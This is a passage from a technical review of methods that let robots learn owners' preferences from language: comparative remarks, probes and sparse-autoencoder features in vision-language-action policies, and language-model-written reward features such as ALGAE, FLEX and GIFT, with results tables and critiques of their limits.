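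In both simulated tasks, the robot learned faster with carefully chosen queries than with random ones. In a new study with ten people on the real arm, average survey scores were 8.31 per cent higher with the chosen queries. Ratings of the learned behaviour were also higher, but not significantly. Hirota's group points out that the robot had only 32 trajectories to choose from and showed 20 of them, so random and careful selection picked mostly the same ones. The simulations were the fairer test because they had hundreds of trajectories.

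### Where the sentences came from

Yang and colleagues stress that their networks need no hand-designed features, but they used such features to build the training data. For the cube task, they defined five: the gripper's height, its speed, its distance from the bottle, its distance from the cube, and how well it lifted the cube. They wrote a few sentences for each direction of change, such as "Move higher" and "Move lower", and had GPT-3.5 expand these into 629 sentences. They then paired trajectories and attached to each pair a sentence about a feature that differed between the two.

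The designers' list of features has thus moved from the reward function into the training data. An accuracy of 84.9 per cent means that the networks used camera images and readings of the arm's position to largely recover five quantities the designers already had. That is an achievement, and the robot no longer needs a formula for each quantity at run time. But the simulated users judged trajectories by the same five features, so the experiments could not reveal a concept missing from the list.

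A missing concept would be easy to overlook. Suppose the robot's training covered speed, height and distance from the person, and the owner says "farther from the laptop". The language model will still produce an embedding for this sentence, and training has pushed sentence embeddings towards a length of 1. The robot therefore has no obvious sign that the phrase is unfamiliar, and it changes the imagined trajectory as much as it would for a familiar one, perhaps moving it away from the person. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is limited to feedback about objects included in its pretraining.

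### When two things always change together

Unrelated differences average out of a phrase's direction only if they vary from pair to pair. The Yang group encouraged this variation by training the simulated arms under many weightings of the features. If the laptop always stands in front of its owner, for example, averaging won't separate the laptop from the owner.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, studied an extreme case in simulation. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each training task the larger cube always had the same colour. A reward learned from comparisons alone could explain every choice by colour. Their method, ReCouPLe, attaches a reason to each comparison, here "the cube is larger", and uses its embedding ψ to split a trajectory's embedding in two:

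part along the reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

remainder = φ − part along the reason.

Training makes the part of each trajectory that lies along the reason account for the person's choice. The version that did best on the cubes also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories towards equal reward. Suppose the chosen and rejected trajectories differ by 1 in size and by 1 in redness, and the person gives size as the reason. The comparison alone would allow a reward for either feature. Training with the reason attributes the choice to size, and equalizing the remainders' rewards removes any reward for redness.

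The researchers then swapped the colours. The table gives the share of new comparisons that each reward function got right on the task of picking up the larger cube, with camera images as input.

| Training | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons only | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| comparisons, with an added loss for the reason | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, with equal remainders | 70.7% | 96.0% |

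The middle row shows that teaching the robot which direction matches "larger" helped, but colour could still explain the choices, so the training had to rule that out as well. When the robot received object positions instead of images, however, the same version of ReCouPLe did slightly worse than plain comparisons on one of the four tasks (86.0 per cent against 90.7).

Owners would not have to explain every choice. In the version with object positions, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on the picking task from 54.0 to 78.3 per cent. Using sixteen different wordings of the reason slightly improved the result. However, a program supplied all the reasons, and in the cube experiments they were always true and always about size. If an owner gave a vague or mistaken reason, the robot would discard the evidence that could correct it.

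### Getting the concepts from people

Users can name the features themselves instead of relying on the designers' list. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed people two trajectories and asked which was better in each of several respects, which people could name themselves. For a task in which a robot moved toast to a plate with a spatula, people made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs, using 41 labels. Some labels may be near-synonyms, as "speed" and "fast" would be, but 41 is still far more than the three to five features in the studies of comparative remarks.

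A single model takes a trajectory and a label, such as "carefulness" or "speed", and returns a reward for that quality, with no separate stage for aligning sentences with trajectories. On four real tasks, robots trained with these scores did better than the next best method by 38 percentage points on average. This is strong evidence that the extra detail is useful, but less direct evidence that the model has learned what the labels mean, because a score for "carefulness" could follow something that merely accompanies careful movement in the data. The method also doesn't work out how much each quality matters to a particular person, so someone has to choose the target scores when the robot runs.

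For the shared space, Yang and colleagues propose using annotated images to generate sentences about every object in the scene. Hirota and colleagues would start with sentences generated from hand-made and learned features, add comparisons that people have described, and have a language model supply further wordings. They would also use a language model to split a remark about several features into remarks about one feature each, and to infer from context which feature someone means by "Be careful around that stove", which does not say what should change.

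Image annotations would help with the laptop. If the generator already has sentences about distance, it can produce the ones it needs once it has the word "laptop" and the laptop's position. Annotations would not help an owner who wants the mug carried "less nervously", because a list of objects doesn't include qualities of movement. A person has to watch pairs of trajectories that differ in nervousness and describe the difference. A language model can then produce a hundred paraphrases of that description, but they all depend on a person first connecting the word to a movement.

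## The view that names can be found for features after training

In a shared space, words get their meaning during training, from the sentences attached to pairs of trajectories. Other researchers start with a trained network and assume it already represents human concepts, either because its task required them or because it learned them from text. On this view, someone only has to find the network's representation of a concept, label it, and strengthen or weaken it.

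Most recent work of this kind is on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. Builders start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot movements. The resulting model is a policy, so it picks actions directly and never scores a trajectory.

### A direction from labelled examples

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A concept probe is a small model that detects a concept from these activations. Kim and colleagues introduced an influential version, the concept activation vector, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that don't, runs both sets through the network, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of activations at one layer. The concept's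 direction is the vector at right angles to this boundary. Any two sets of images yield some direction, so researchers compare its effect on the network's output with the effect of directions fitted to random images. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes this test.

A probe works well even when coordinates mix features. For the mixtures Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, a probe for laptop distance would learn w = (0.71, −0.71), the direction in which that distance increases.

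Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use probes to steer a robot as well as to read it. If the probe's reading falls below a chosen minimum, they add to the activations

change = (minimum − reading) × w / ‖w‖²,

which is the smallest change that brings the reading up to the minimum. If the mug is 3 units from the laptop and the minimum is 4, the change is (0.71, −0.71). This raises the distance by 1 and leaves the height alone. If the reading is already high enough, they add nothing.

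### Labels from the model's own vocabulary

Häon's group avoids the labelled examples. Many layers of these models compute a sum

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …,

where training fixes each vector wᵢ, and aᵢ is the activity of unit i for the current input. The vectors lie in the same space as the model's final output, which in a language model selects the next token (a word or part of one). One can therefore list the tokens that each unit favours. For example, one unit in PaliGemma, the vision-language model underneath the robot policy π₀, favours "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

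Häon and colleagues counted a unit as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They checked ten random units per layer and found these patterns about as often after robot training as before it, even though the trained robot produces only actions. To steer the robot, they picked units whose tokens suggested a word such as "slow" and held those units' activity at a constant value.

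In simulation, "fast" units moved the gripper 27.7 per cent farther on average than "slow" units. On a real arm, "low" units gave the lowest paths and "slow" units the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" units had little effect. The speed result on the real arm is weaker than it sounds because the arm never carried out the slower movements. To compare all versions fairly, the researchers executed only the unmodified policy's actions and recorded what the steered versions would have done at the same moments.

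Buurmeijer's group used the newer policy π₀.₅ to compare both techniques with rewording the instruction. The table gives the percentage of attempts that showed the wanted behaviour, based on 100 attempts for the simulated bottle and 50 for each task on a real arm.

| Wanted behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Units chosen by vocabulary | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
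| hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The probes did best throughout and needed little data. The researchers fitted them to attempts by the unmodified policy, and only 7 of the 50 mug attempts ended at the handle. The vocabulary method was erratic. It nearly matched the probe on the bowls but made results much worse on the bottle, probably because its labels described how words go together in text, while the probe's labels described what the robot did. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster of "slow" units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

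The vocabulary method failed an independent test on a real robot. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) chose units in π₀.₅ using words such as "red", "crimson" and "scarlet", and tried to steer an arm towards red chips instead of yellow ones. The results overlapped with those for random units, and telling the robot "Approach the red chips" worked better.

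### Features found first and named afterwards

A probe can find only a concept that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder first splits activations into features, which people then try to name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that one is used because a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes many of them. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them, which favors some axes over others. For example, if grasping and pouring rarely happen together, separate features for them are mostly off, whereas a mixture would be on during both.

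Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, named such features by hand. They plotted a feature's activity beside the camera frames of one episode, then searched the whole dataset for the episodes where the feature was most active. They called a feature general if its bursts of activity matched the same kind of event across varied episodes, and memorised if it responded to one or two scenes. Of 120 randomly chosen features, 95 had an activity pattern that a person could interpret.

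An automatic classifier classified 97 per cent of π₀.₅'s features as memorised rather than general when the policy had trained on 130 simulated tasks, and 89 per cent when it had trained on 1,545 real-robot tasks. These figures are rough, because the classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled features per dataset, and the researchers had left out ambiguous ones. But they suggest that a feature that seems to mean "near the laptop" may well represent one particular desk.

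Swann and colleagues also checked two labels by steering in simulation. Turning up a feature labelled "lined up above the object" made the robot hover there without grasping. Turning up a feature labelled "carrying the object to its goal" made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the goal, and on one task it pushed the basket out of the way. Each feature had the expected effect on three tasks. These results support the labels, although an owner wouldn't ask for either behaviour.

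However, knowing that a feature affects behaviour isn't enough to name it. Jin's group scored features by whether their activity changed at recurring events such as a grasp or a release. In the policy OpenVLA, switching off single high-scoring features cut the success rate in simulation from 68 to 49 per cent on average, while switching off random ones made almost no difference. In π₀.₅, amplifying either of two features, one of them from a random sample, made the robot lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher without failing the task. Jin's group says the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

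### Concepts that have no single direction

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction, which suits something that is either present or absent. A distance is always present and varies smoothly, and the network may represent it along a curve. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that, in that case, a sparse autoencoder covers the curve with many features, each active on a short stretch. Laptop distance might be split into separate features for "close", "medium" and "far", and increasing any one of them would not mean "farther".

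That paper's remedy is to give each feature a small block of coordinates, typically three. The experimenters told a robot to pick up one object and edited its representation of the noun so that the robot would go to another. An automatic search had chosen the edits because they worked, so nobody needed to name them. The robot went to the new object in all 60 trials when each feature was a block, and in 88 per cent of trials when each was a single direction.

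Blocks reintroduce the freedom of the matrix A on a smaller scale, because the axes inside a block can rotate without changing how well it reconstructs the activations. A researcher who has labelled a block "gripper position" must still find out which direction within the block corresponds to up.

### When the label fits and the network uses something else

If the laptop never moves, a probe for laptop distance may measure the mug's position on the desk instead and still pass every test at that desk. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) argue in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that the problem is general, because objects and their usual locations vary together in every feature a policy learns.

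They tested it by recording a policy's activations during one task and inserting them while the policy performed another. In simulation, π₀.₅ followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, despite seeing a different scene. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or another block.

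For π₀.₅, though, the inserted activations came from the last two layers of the part that generates movements. Even a policy that represented objects perfectly would have to turn "the block" into a position by then. By contrast, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports redirection trials in which edits to an early layer worked even though the objects changed places in every trial. So a name for an object is more likely to be accurate in early layers, and a label found near the output may well describe a place.

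### A policy's features and a reward's features

None of these experiments changed a reward. Steering pushes a policy towards a behaviour but doesn't specify how much the owner cares about it. A robot steered to keep at least 20 centimetres away gets the same push whether keeping that distance means a slightly longer route or a spilled drink, whereas a reward would let it weigh those outcomes. A policy also learns from what demonstrators did, so it may have no feature for something that matters to the owner but never affected the demonstrations.

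Probes could nevertheless work for rewards, and in one respect more easily. To act on "stay farther from the laptop", the robot can add the probe's reading to the reward:

new reward = old reward + k × reading,

where k says how much the request counts. With k = 1, this changes the weights on the mixtures by (0.71, −0.71), as the request requires. The old reward need never have used laptop distance, because the probe only has to measure it. But it has to measure it correctly for every trajectory the robot considers. A planner looks for high scores, and it will find any odd movement that the probe mistakes for distance.

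The vocabulary method is harder to transfer because a reward network trained from scratch on positions and rotations, like those in the mug task of Hwang and colleagues, has no vocabulary we could use to interpret it.

### Explaining an opaque agent in the user's words

In the steering experiments, researchers chose the labels, the layers and the steering strength. An owner who says "be careful with that" provides none of these, and may mean something different by "careful" than a researcher did when labeling a feature. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) start from the user's concepts instead. They aim to explain an agent's decisions without requiring the user to understand its internal representation.

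The user lists concepts that seem relevant, and the system trains a classifier for each from positive and negative examples. The user then proposes an alternative plan and asks why the agent didn't follow it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system might answer that moving left fails when there is a skull on the left. If the alternative would work but has a higher cost, the system gives a minimum cost, such as at least 500 for attacking when there is a skull on the left. For the mug, the owner could ask "Why didn't you go left?" and be told that passing over the laptop costs at least 5.

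To explain a failed action, the system first lists the concepts that were absent when it failed. It then samples similar states and tries the action there. If the action succeeds in a state without a given concept, the action doesn't require that concept, so the system removes it from the list. The remaining concepts are candidate explanations. If none remain, the system reports that the user's vocabulary is insufficient. This is an advantage over the shared space of Yang and colleagues, which assigns an embedding to any phrase, even an unfamiliar one.

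Since classifiers make mistakes, Sreedharan and colleagues don't cross a concept off after one contrary reading. They use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the action requires it. A required concept must be present whenever the action succeeds, while an irrelevant one is present only at its usual rate. Suppose a concept holds in half of all states and its classifier is right 99 per cent of the time. If the action succeeds and the classifier reports the concept as present, the odds that the action requires it rise by a factor of

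0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 1.98.

Ten such successes multiply the odds by more than 900. If the concept holds in 98 per cent of states, each success multiplies the odds by only 1.02, and ten successes multiply them by about 1.2. This happened in one of the game tests, where the correct explanation involved a very common concept and reached a probability of 0.51. The system still ranked it first because it had eliminated the others.

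People found the explanations useful. In a box-pushing puzzle game, the 23 participants who received them finished in 44 seconds on average. The 25 who instead saw a picture highlighting the parts of the screen that mattered to an agent took 134 seconds.

The probability estimates whether an action requires a concept, given how often the classifier agrees with its training labels, but not whether those labels match what the user meant. For the puzzle games, 13 students described the concepts in their own words, and the researchers wrote scripts to generate examples of them. A classifier can agree with such a script 99 per cent of the time and still disagree with the student who suggested "next to the wall" about which positions count. Users can also supply the examples themselves. The mug's owner could mark some positions as too close to the laptop and others as acceptable, and "too close"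 would then have the owner's meaning, at least for positions like the marked ones.

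## The view that features should be written in words from the start

Sreedharan and colleagues let users name the concepts first and then trained a classifier for each one. Other researchers write the concepts directly into the reward, so every feature has a name from the start. Each feature consists of a phrase, such as "distance to the laptop", and a few lines of code that compute it from the positions of the mug and the laptop. The matrix A therefore never mixes laptop distance with height, and the robot only has to learn the weights.

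Another advantage of code over a learned feature is that people can read, test and correct it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to entire reward functions. A language model looks at demonstrations and writes a reward program, which the system scores by how well it separates the expert's states from others. The system then shows the model the states that the program handled worst and prompts it for a repair. A mixture such as Ψ₁ has no line of code to correct in this way. Sapora and colleagues also point out that a reward is often far simpler than the behaviour it calls for. A few lines of code can express staying away from a laptop, but finding the joint movements to do so requires a planner.

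### Matching a sentence to a written description

In the simplest version, people write both the phrases and the code. Yow, Garg and colleagues (2024) made eight templates by hand for *ExTraCT*. Two are for moving closer to an object or farther from it, and the robot's object detector fills in the object's name. The other six move the gripper up, down, left, right, forward or backward. Each template comes with several ordinary phrases, such as "Stay away from the laptop" and "Increase distance to the laptop".

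When the owner says something, a small language model turns the sentence and all the phrases into embeddings. The robot scores how similar each phrase is to the sentence, where 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way, and picks the template whose phrase scores highest. If no phrase reaches 0.6, the robot can tell the owner it found no match. Otherwise it pushes the path in the chosen direction. For "farther from the laptop", it moves only the points within a fixed radius of the laptop, each directly away from it. This changes one trajectory and sets no weights, so the correction does not carry over to the next time the robot does the task.

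Yow and colleagues compared their system, ExTraCT, with LaTTe, a network trained to turn a sentence and a path directly into a new path. On 65,261 examples from LaTTe's own dataset, ExTraCT moved the path the right way in 86 per cent of corrections about objects, while LaTTe did so in 53 per cent, little better than chance. For corrections such as "go up", both systems succeeded just over 92 per cent of the time.

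They then asked 15 people to judge 15 corrections each in simulation. ExTraCT got 27 of the 225 wrong, and the researchers could identify the cause of each error. Twelve requests had no template, such as "Move below the fridge", and ten sentences contained two requests at once. In the other five, the robot picked the wrong template. It matched "Stay further away from the pineapple" to "Stay close to pineapple" and moved towards the fruit.

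The 0.6 threshold cannot prevent this kind of error. In a similar test, "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat" had a similarity of 0.91 to "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat", so a match can pass the threshold and still make the robot do the opposite of what its owner asked. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in text embeddings and reduced it by training on pairs of trajectories. Yow's group added the misunderstood phrases to the templates, and the mismatches disappeared. They checked this on the sentences that had caused the trouble, so the result shows that the errors are easy to repair but is little evidence of how the robot would handle the next unexpected phrase.

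### Asking a language model what a demonstration shows

A hand-written list leads back to the problem of missing features. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, have a language model extend the list when it fails to explain what the user did. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a short list, such as distance to the goal, and repeats a loop:

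1. Fit the weights to the demonstrations, using the noisily rational model.
2. Compute the best trajectory under the fitted reward.
3. Show GPT-4o this trajectory and the demonstration, and ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
4. Ask GPT-4o for code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.

The loop ends when the robot's best trajectory is close enough to the demonstration. Step 2 is included because the language model could infer little from a list of weights, whereas a path that runs over a laptop is easy to interpret.

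Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, with one feature missing each time. They scored the learned behaviour from 0 (the worst trajectory under the user's true reward) to 1 (the best). The table gives the scores after they moved the relevant object.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at the start | Model also sets the weights | Raw state, no features |
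|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance to the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| distance to the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Learning from the raw state did little better than picking trajectories at random, which scored between 0.34 and 0.38. ALGAE did very well on the laptop, but on the person it did no better than a plain request to the language model. When the model listed features without seeing a contrast, it tended to include many irrelevant ones. This hurt performance more on a real Spot robot in a cluttered room, where the model proposed positions relative to every object in view, and ALGAE's lead grew.

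The word "explanations" in the title can mislead, because in ALGAE the user only gives demonstrations and GPT-4o supplies the explanations. In the example of routes A and B, the demonstration of A differs from B both in its distance from the laptop and in its closeness to the person. GPT-4o would probably choose the laptop as the explanation, because people often worry about spilling coffee on laptops. This is a belief about owners in general, so in Bayesian terms it belongs in the prior P(θ) and adds no evidence about this particular owner. If nine owners in ten worry about their laptops, the guess is right nine times in ten. The tenth owner's demonstration fits the laptop feature just as well, so the loop stops with the wrong feature.

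The experiments also gave ALGAE help that a real robot would lack. To decide when to stop, it compared trajectories using the user's true features, which it is supposed to discover. Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is now doing the right thing.

### Three kinds of edit

ALGAE can only add features. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can also broaden and remove them, based on what the user says. FLEX uses language to identify which features matter, because words carry meaning that a path does not, and then uses demonstrations to set the weights.

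They model a correction as follows. The owner watches the robot, compares its path with the one they had in mind, and says something about the difference. If Φ is the robot's feature set and Φ* is the owner's, Bayes' rule gives

P(Φ* | Φ, correction) ∝ P(correction | Φ*, Φ) × P(Φ* | Φ).

An owner who cares about the laptop is likely to say "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" when the robot's feature list omits it. The owner is less likely to say this when the list already includes the laptop, since the robot would then probably have kept clear of it. For the last factor, the prior, the designers treat all feature sets as equally probable.

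FLEX asks GPT-4o for the best feature set directly, in three steps, without computing these probabilities. The uniform prior therefore has little practical effect, because GPT-4o's answers reflect strong assumptions about what people want. Skipping the probabilities also leaves the robot without a measure of how likely the feature set is to be correct.

In the first step, ADD, GPT-4o judges whether the current features already account for the correction. If they do not, it names one new feature and then writes the code for it. In the laptop example, the new feature is distance to the laptop.

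In the next step, GENERALIZE, GPT-4o writes a sentence or two describing the intent behind the correction, which here might be to protect devices that liquid would damage. It then checks each feature against this intent and broadens those that are too narrow, so that distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronics. The new code replaces the old, so the number of features stays the same.

MASK checks the listed features one at a time to see whether each is still needed for the reward. At this step, it would remove an irrelevant feature for distance to a bowl. The designers tried asking about the whole list at once and got less consistent answers.

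The order matters because each step works on the results of the one before. A feature created by ADD can be broadened in the same pass, and MASK works on every feature in its final form.

To test whether a robot needs all three edits, the researchers built seven scenarios in which it crosses a nine-by-nine grid. In the kitchen scenario, the robot has to avoid hot appliances, and the fridge is irrelevant. They compared FLEX with three alternatives: a version of ALGAE that also received the user's correction, a method that starts from an exhaustive list of features and only removes them, and prompting GPT-4o once for a new list. The scores use the same scale from 0 to 1.

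| Edits the scenario needs | FLEX | ALGAE (adds only) | Removes only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| all three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

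The single-prompt method used the same language model and could in principle have made every edit, so its erratic scores are good evidence that splitting the task into steps helps.

The scenarios are less informative about whether FLEX can identify what an individual wants. Three of the kitchen scenarios start from the same two features, the distances to the goal and to the fridge, and use the same correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Yet the right answer is a heat-source feature with the fridge feature left alone in one, a stove feature and no fridge feature in another, and a heat-source feature and no fridge feature in the third. The correction doesn't specify which of these the user wants, so the difference must come from the rest of the prompt, which describes the task and the scene. Two people who said the same words in the same kitchen would get the same edit, even if one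 was worried about the stove and the other about everything hot.

The researchers also ran each operation alone, 105 times, and compared its output with the expected edit. ADD was wrong in 8.6 per cent of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7 per cent and MASK in 3.8 per cent. If such errors were independent, FLEX would make at least one mistake on about one correction in six. The rewards in the table, averaged over five random arrangements, are still nearly perfect, perhaps because some of these mistakes barely lower the reward or because those five runs were lucky.

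### Corrections that build on one another

A household robot would collect corrections for months, so the researchers also tested sequences of five corrections on a simulated arm. In one sequence, the user wants to protect all electronics from spilled coffee. At first the user sees only a bowl, wrongly thinks it is relevant, and says "Go near the bowl." A laptop appears, and the user says "Don't spill on my laptop." Then the bowl and the laptop are in the same place, so one feature pulls the arm toward that spot while the other pushes it away, and the user takes back the request about the bowl.

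In the fourth stage, a phone lies at the laptop's position. The robot keeps clear of both, and the user is satisfied, although the robot may have no feature that covers phones. A user who judges by behaviour alone can't notice this until the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone and the robot carries coffee over the phone. If the features were named, someone could read the list and see "laptop" where it should say "electronics".

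Two similar sequences involved a candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. Since the phone comes up only in the last stage of the coffee sequence, FLEX must usually have broadened "laptop" to "electronics" well before then.

Twelve people then tried FLEX, the modified ALGAE and the removal method, each on a different one of the three tasks. They typed a correction at each of the five stages and rated each method afterwards on a seven-point scale. FLEX had the highest average on all five qualities, but only some of the differences were statistically significant:

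| Quality | FLEX compared with ALGAE | FLEX compared with removal only |
|---|---|---|
| understanding of intent | higher (p = 0.006) | higher (p = 0.031) |
| task performance | higher (p = 0.035) | not significant |
| no unintended changes | higher (p = 0.047) | not significant (p = 0.074) |
| ease of use | not significant | not significant |
| collaboration | not significant | not significant |

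Participants worded their own corrections, which is an advance on using sentences that researchers write. However, the researchers chose the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed the ideal trajectory beside the robot's current one. Participants therefore described a visible difference, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong and working out what. They also watched a simulation, because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. The study is reasonable evidence that FLEX can handle ordinary phrasing, but it did not test whether FLEX can understand unusual preferences, because every preset preference was one that most people would share.

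### Carrying a reward over to new objects

FLEX broadens a feature by rewriting its code. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the features and weights as they are and changes the description of the new scene that the robot feeds into its old reward. If the robot has learned to keep a mug away from a laptop and now finds a phone on the desk, GIFT enters the phone's position in place of the laptop's, and the robot keeps the mug away from the phone.

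GIFT uses GPT-4o to decide which objects can stand in for which. GPT-4o receives the user's demonstrations and default trajectories, such as the shortest path, from the same scenes, as named quantities that change over time. From these it generates a description of the likely intent, for example keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. It then uses this intent to assign each new object either to a training object or to a class of distractors, which the reward ignores.

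The user's intent matters because objects can be alike in many ways. If the robot has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class, comparing images favours a broomstick and comparing words favours a toothbrush. The right choice is modelling clay, which resembles a paintbrush only as an art supply. If the user were setting aside painting supplies instead, the clay would be wrong too.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects unseen in training. They measured how often the adapted reward was higher for whichever of two trajectories the user would prefer. GIFT did about 7 per cent better than the next best method when placing a mug and sweeping up a spill, and about 20 per cent better when packing a bag and storing things in a drawer. One of the other methods used the same language model without the inferred intent, so the intent itself made a difference.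 On a real robot arm, the adapted rewards favoured packing the clay and storing a phone among the valuables.

They also give a bound on the error that the substitution can cause. In simplified form,

error ≤ L × Σ (1 − similarity),

where the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory, similarity lies between 0 and 1, and L limits how much the reward can differ between dissimilar states. GIFT's judgements are yes or no, so when it decides that a phone is like a laptop, the similarity is 1 and the bound is zero. That seems too good to be true, and it depends on the assumption behind the bound, which is that states with a similarity of 1 deserve the same reward. An owner who would mind a ruined laptop far more than a ruined calculator violates it.

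GIFT's explanations, like ALGAE's, come from the model, not the user. GIFT also instructs GPT-4o to think in categories and avoid naming particular objects. This helps when the user has a category in mind, but it almost rules out the right answer when the user cares about one laptop because it holds the only copy of a thesis.

### Does the code measure what its name says?

A name is only useful if the code behind it computes the right quantity. The prompts in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* show how easily the two can come apart. They include sample features for GPT-4o to imitate, and the sample for the robot arm has the name "distance_to_book". At each moment it computes

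max(0, 0.4 − horizontal distance to the book).

The feature called "distance" measures closeness, since its value rises as the gripper gets closer. The value is 0.3 at a distance of 0.1, 0.1 at a distance of 0.3, and zero beyond 0.4. The sample for the grid has a similar name, but its value rises with distance.

This does no harm inside FLEX, because the demonstrations set the weight and give it whichever sign makes the robot behave properly. But a person who saw a negative weight on "distance_to_laptop" in the list would conclude that the robot was rewarded for being near the laptop. A program that responded to "farther" by raising that weight would send the mug towards the laptop.

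The sample also divides by the number of matching objects. Suppose the mug passes 0.1 from the laptop, which gives a value of 0.3 when the laptop is the only device on the desk. If the feature covers electronics and a phone lies at the far end, the value is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. The weight hasn't changed, so the robot penalizes passing near the laptop half as much. With three other devices on the desk, all far from the mug, it penalizes this a quarter as much. Probably no owner would want a phone in the room to reduce the penalty for passing near a laptop, and the name "distance to electronics" doesn't indicate that it would.

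Automatic checks rarely look for errors of this kind. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) tests whether generated code runs and returns output of the right shape and type, so the misleading distance feature would pass. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, counts the reward-writing system Eureka as having a real check, because it trains a policy on each candidate reward and ranks the results by a known measure of success at the task. The survey notes that two other systems, Code-as-Monitor and ReKep, rely on generated constraints but don't check them against what the task requires. There is no known measure of success for one person's preferences, because that is what the robot is trying to learn.

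Demonstrations can take its place to some extent. Sapora and colleagues used them to expose faulty code, although their method needed about 2,000 calls to a language model for each simulated walking task. But demonstrations would not catch the reversed distance, because a negative weight on the feature would fit them just as well. A more direct test is to place the mug at three distances from the laptop and see whether the feature's value rises. That takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the owner, so it is strange that such tests aren't routine. Detecting the dilution by a second device requires a different test, which keeps the laptop fixed and adds other objects to the desk.

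### Who describes the scene?

In FLEX's experiments, feature code gets the laptop's position from a file that lists every object's position and properties. The laptop's listed properties are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's also include "metal" and "electronic". The instructions allow GPT-4o to generalize only by using these listed properties.

FLEX gets from "laptop" to "electronic" by choosing from four words that the researchers supplied. The choice still takes some understanding, because "metal" describes the laptop and the phone equally well but would be wrong. But if nobody had written "electronic" in the file, FLEX could not have chosen it. Yang and colleagues moved the designers' list of features from the reward into the training sentences, and FLEX moves part of it into the description of the scene.

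GIFT also works from symbolic descriptions, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy descriptions might cause failures they have not explored. This looks like the easier of the view's problems to solve. Yow and colleagues got object names and positions from cameras, and Peng's group used image segmentation and captioning on the Spot robot. A language model given the word "phone" can infer that a phone is electronic.

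The ADD prompt asks for a feature that code can compute from the agent's position relative to other things in the scene, but some wishes don't concern objects. An owner who wants the mug carried "less nervously" would get either no feature or the wrong one. The researchers limit their claims to slow handling of rigid objects, where the relevant features are easy to describe in words. They expect faster tasks or soft materials to need other input besides language.

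### Owners whom common sense gets wrong

The FLEX paper and Peng and colleagues both state the same main limitation. Their methods work when the language model correctly predicts what the user wants, and fail when a preference is personal or surprising.

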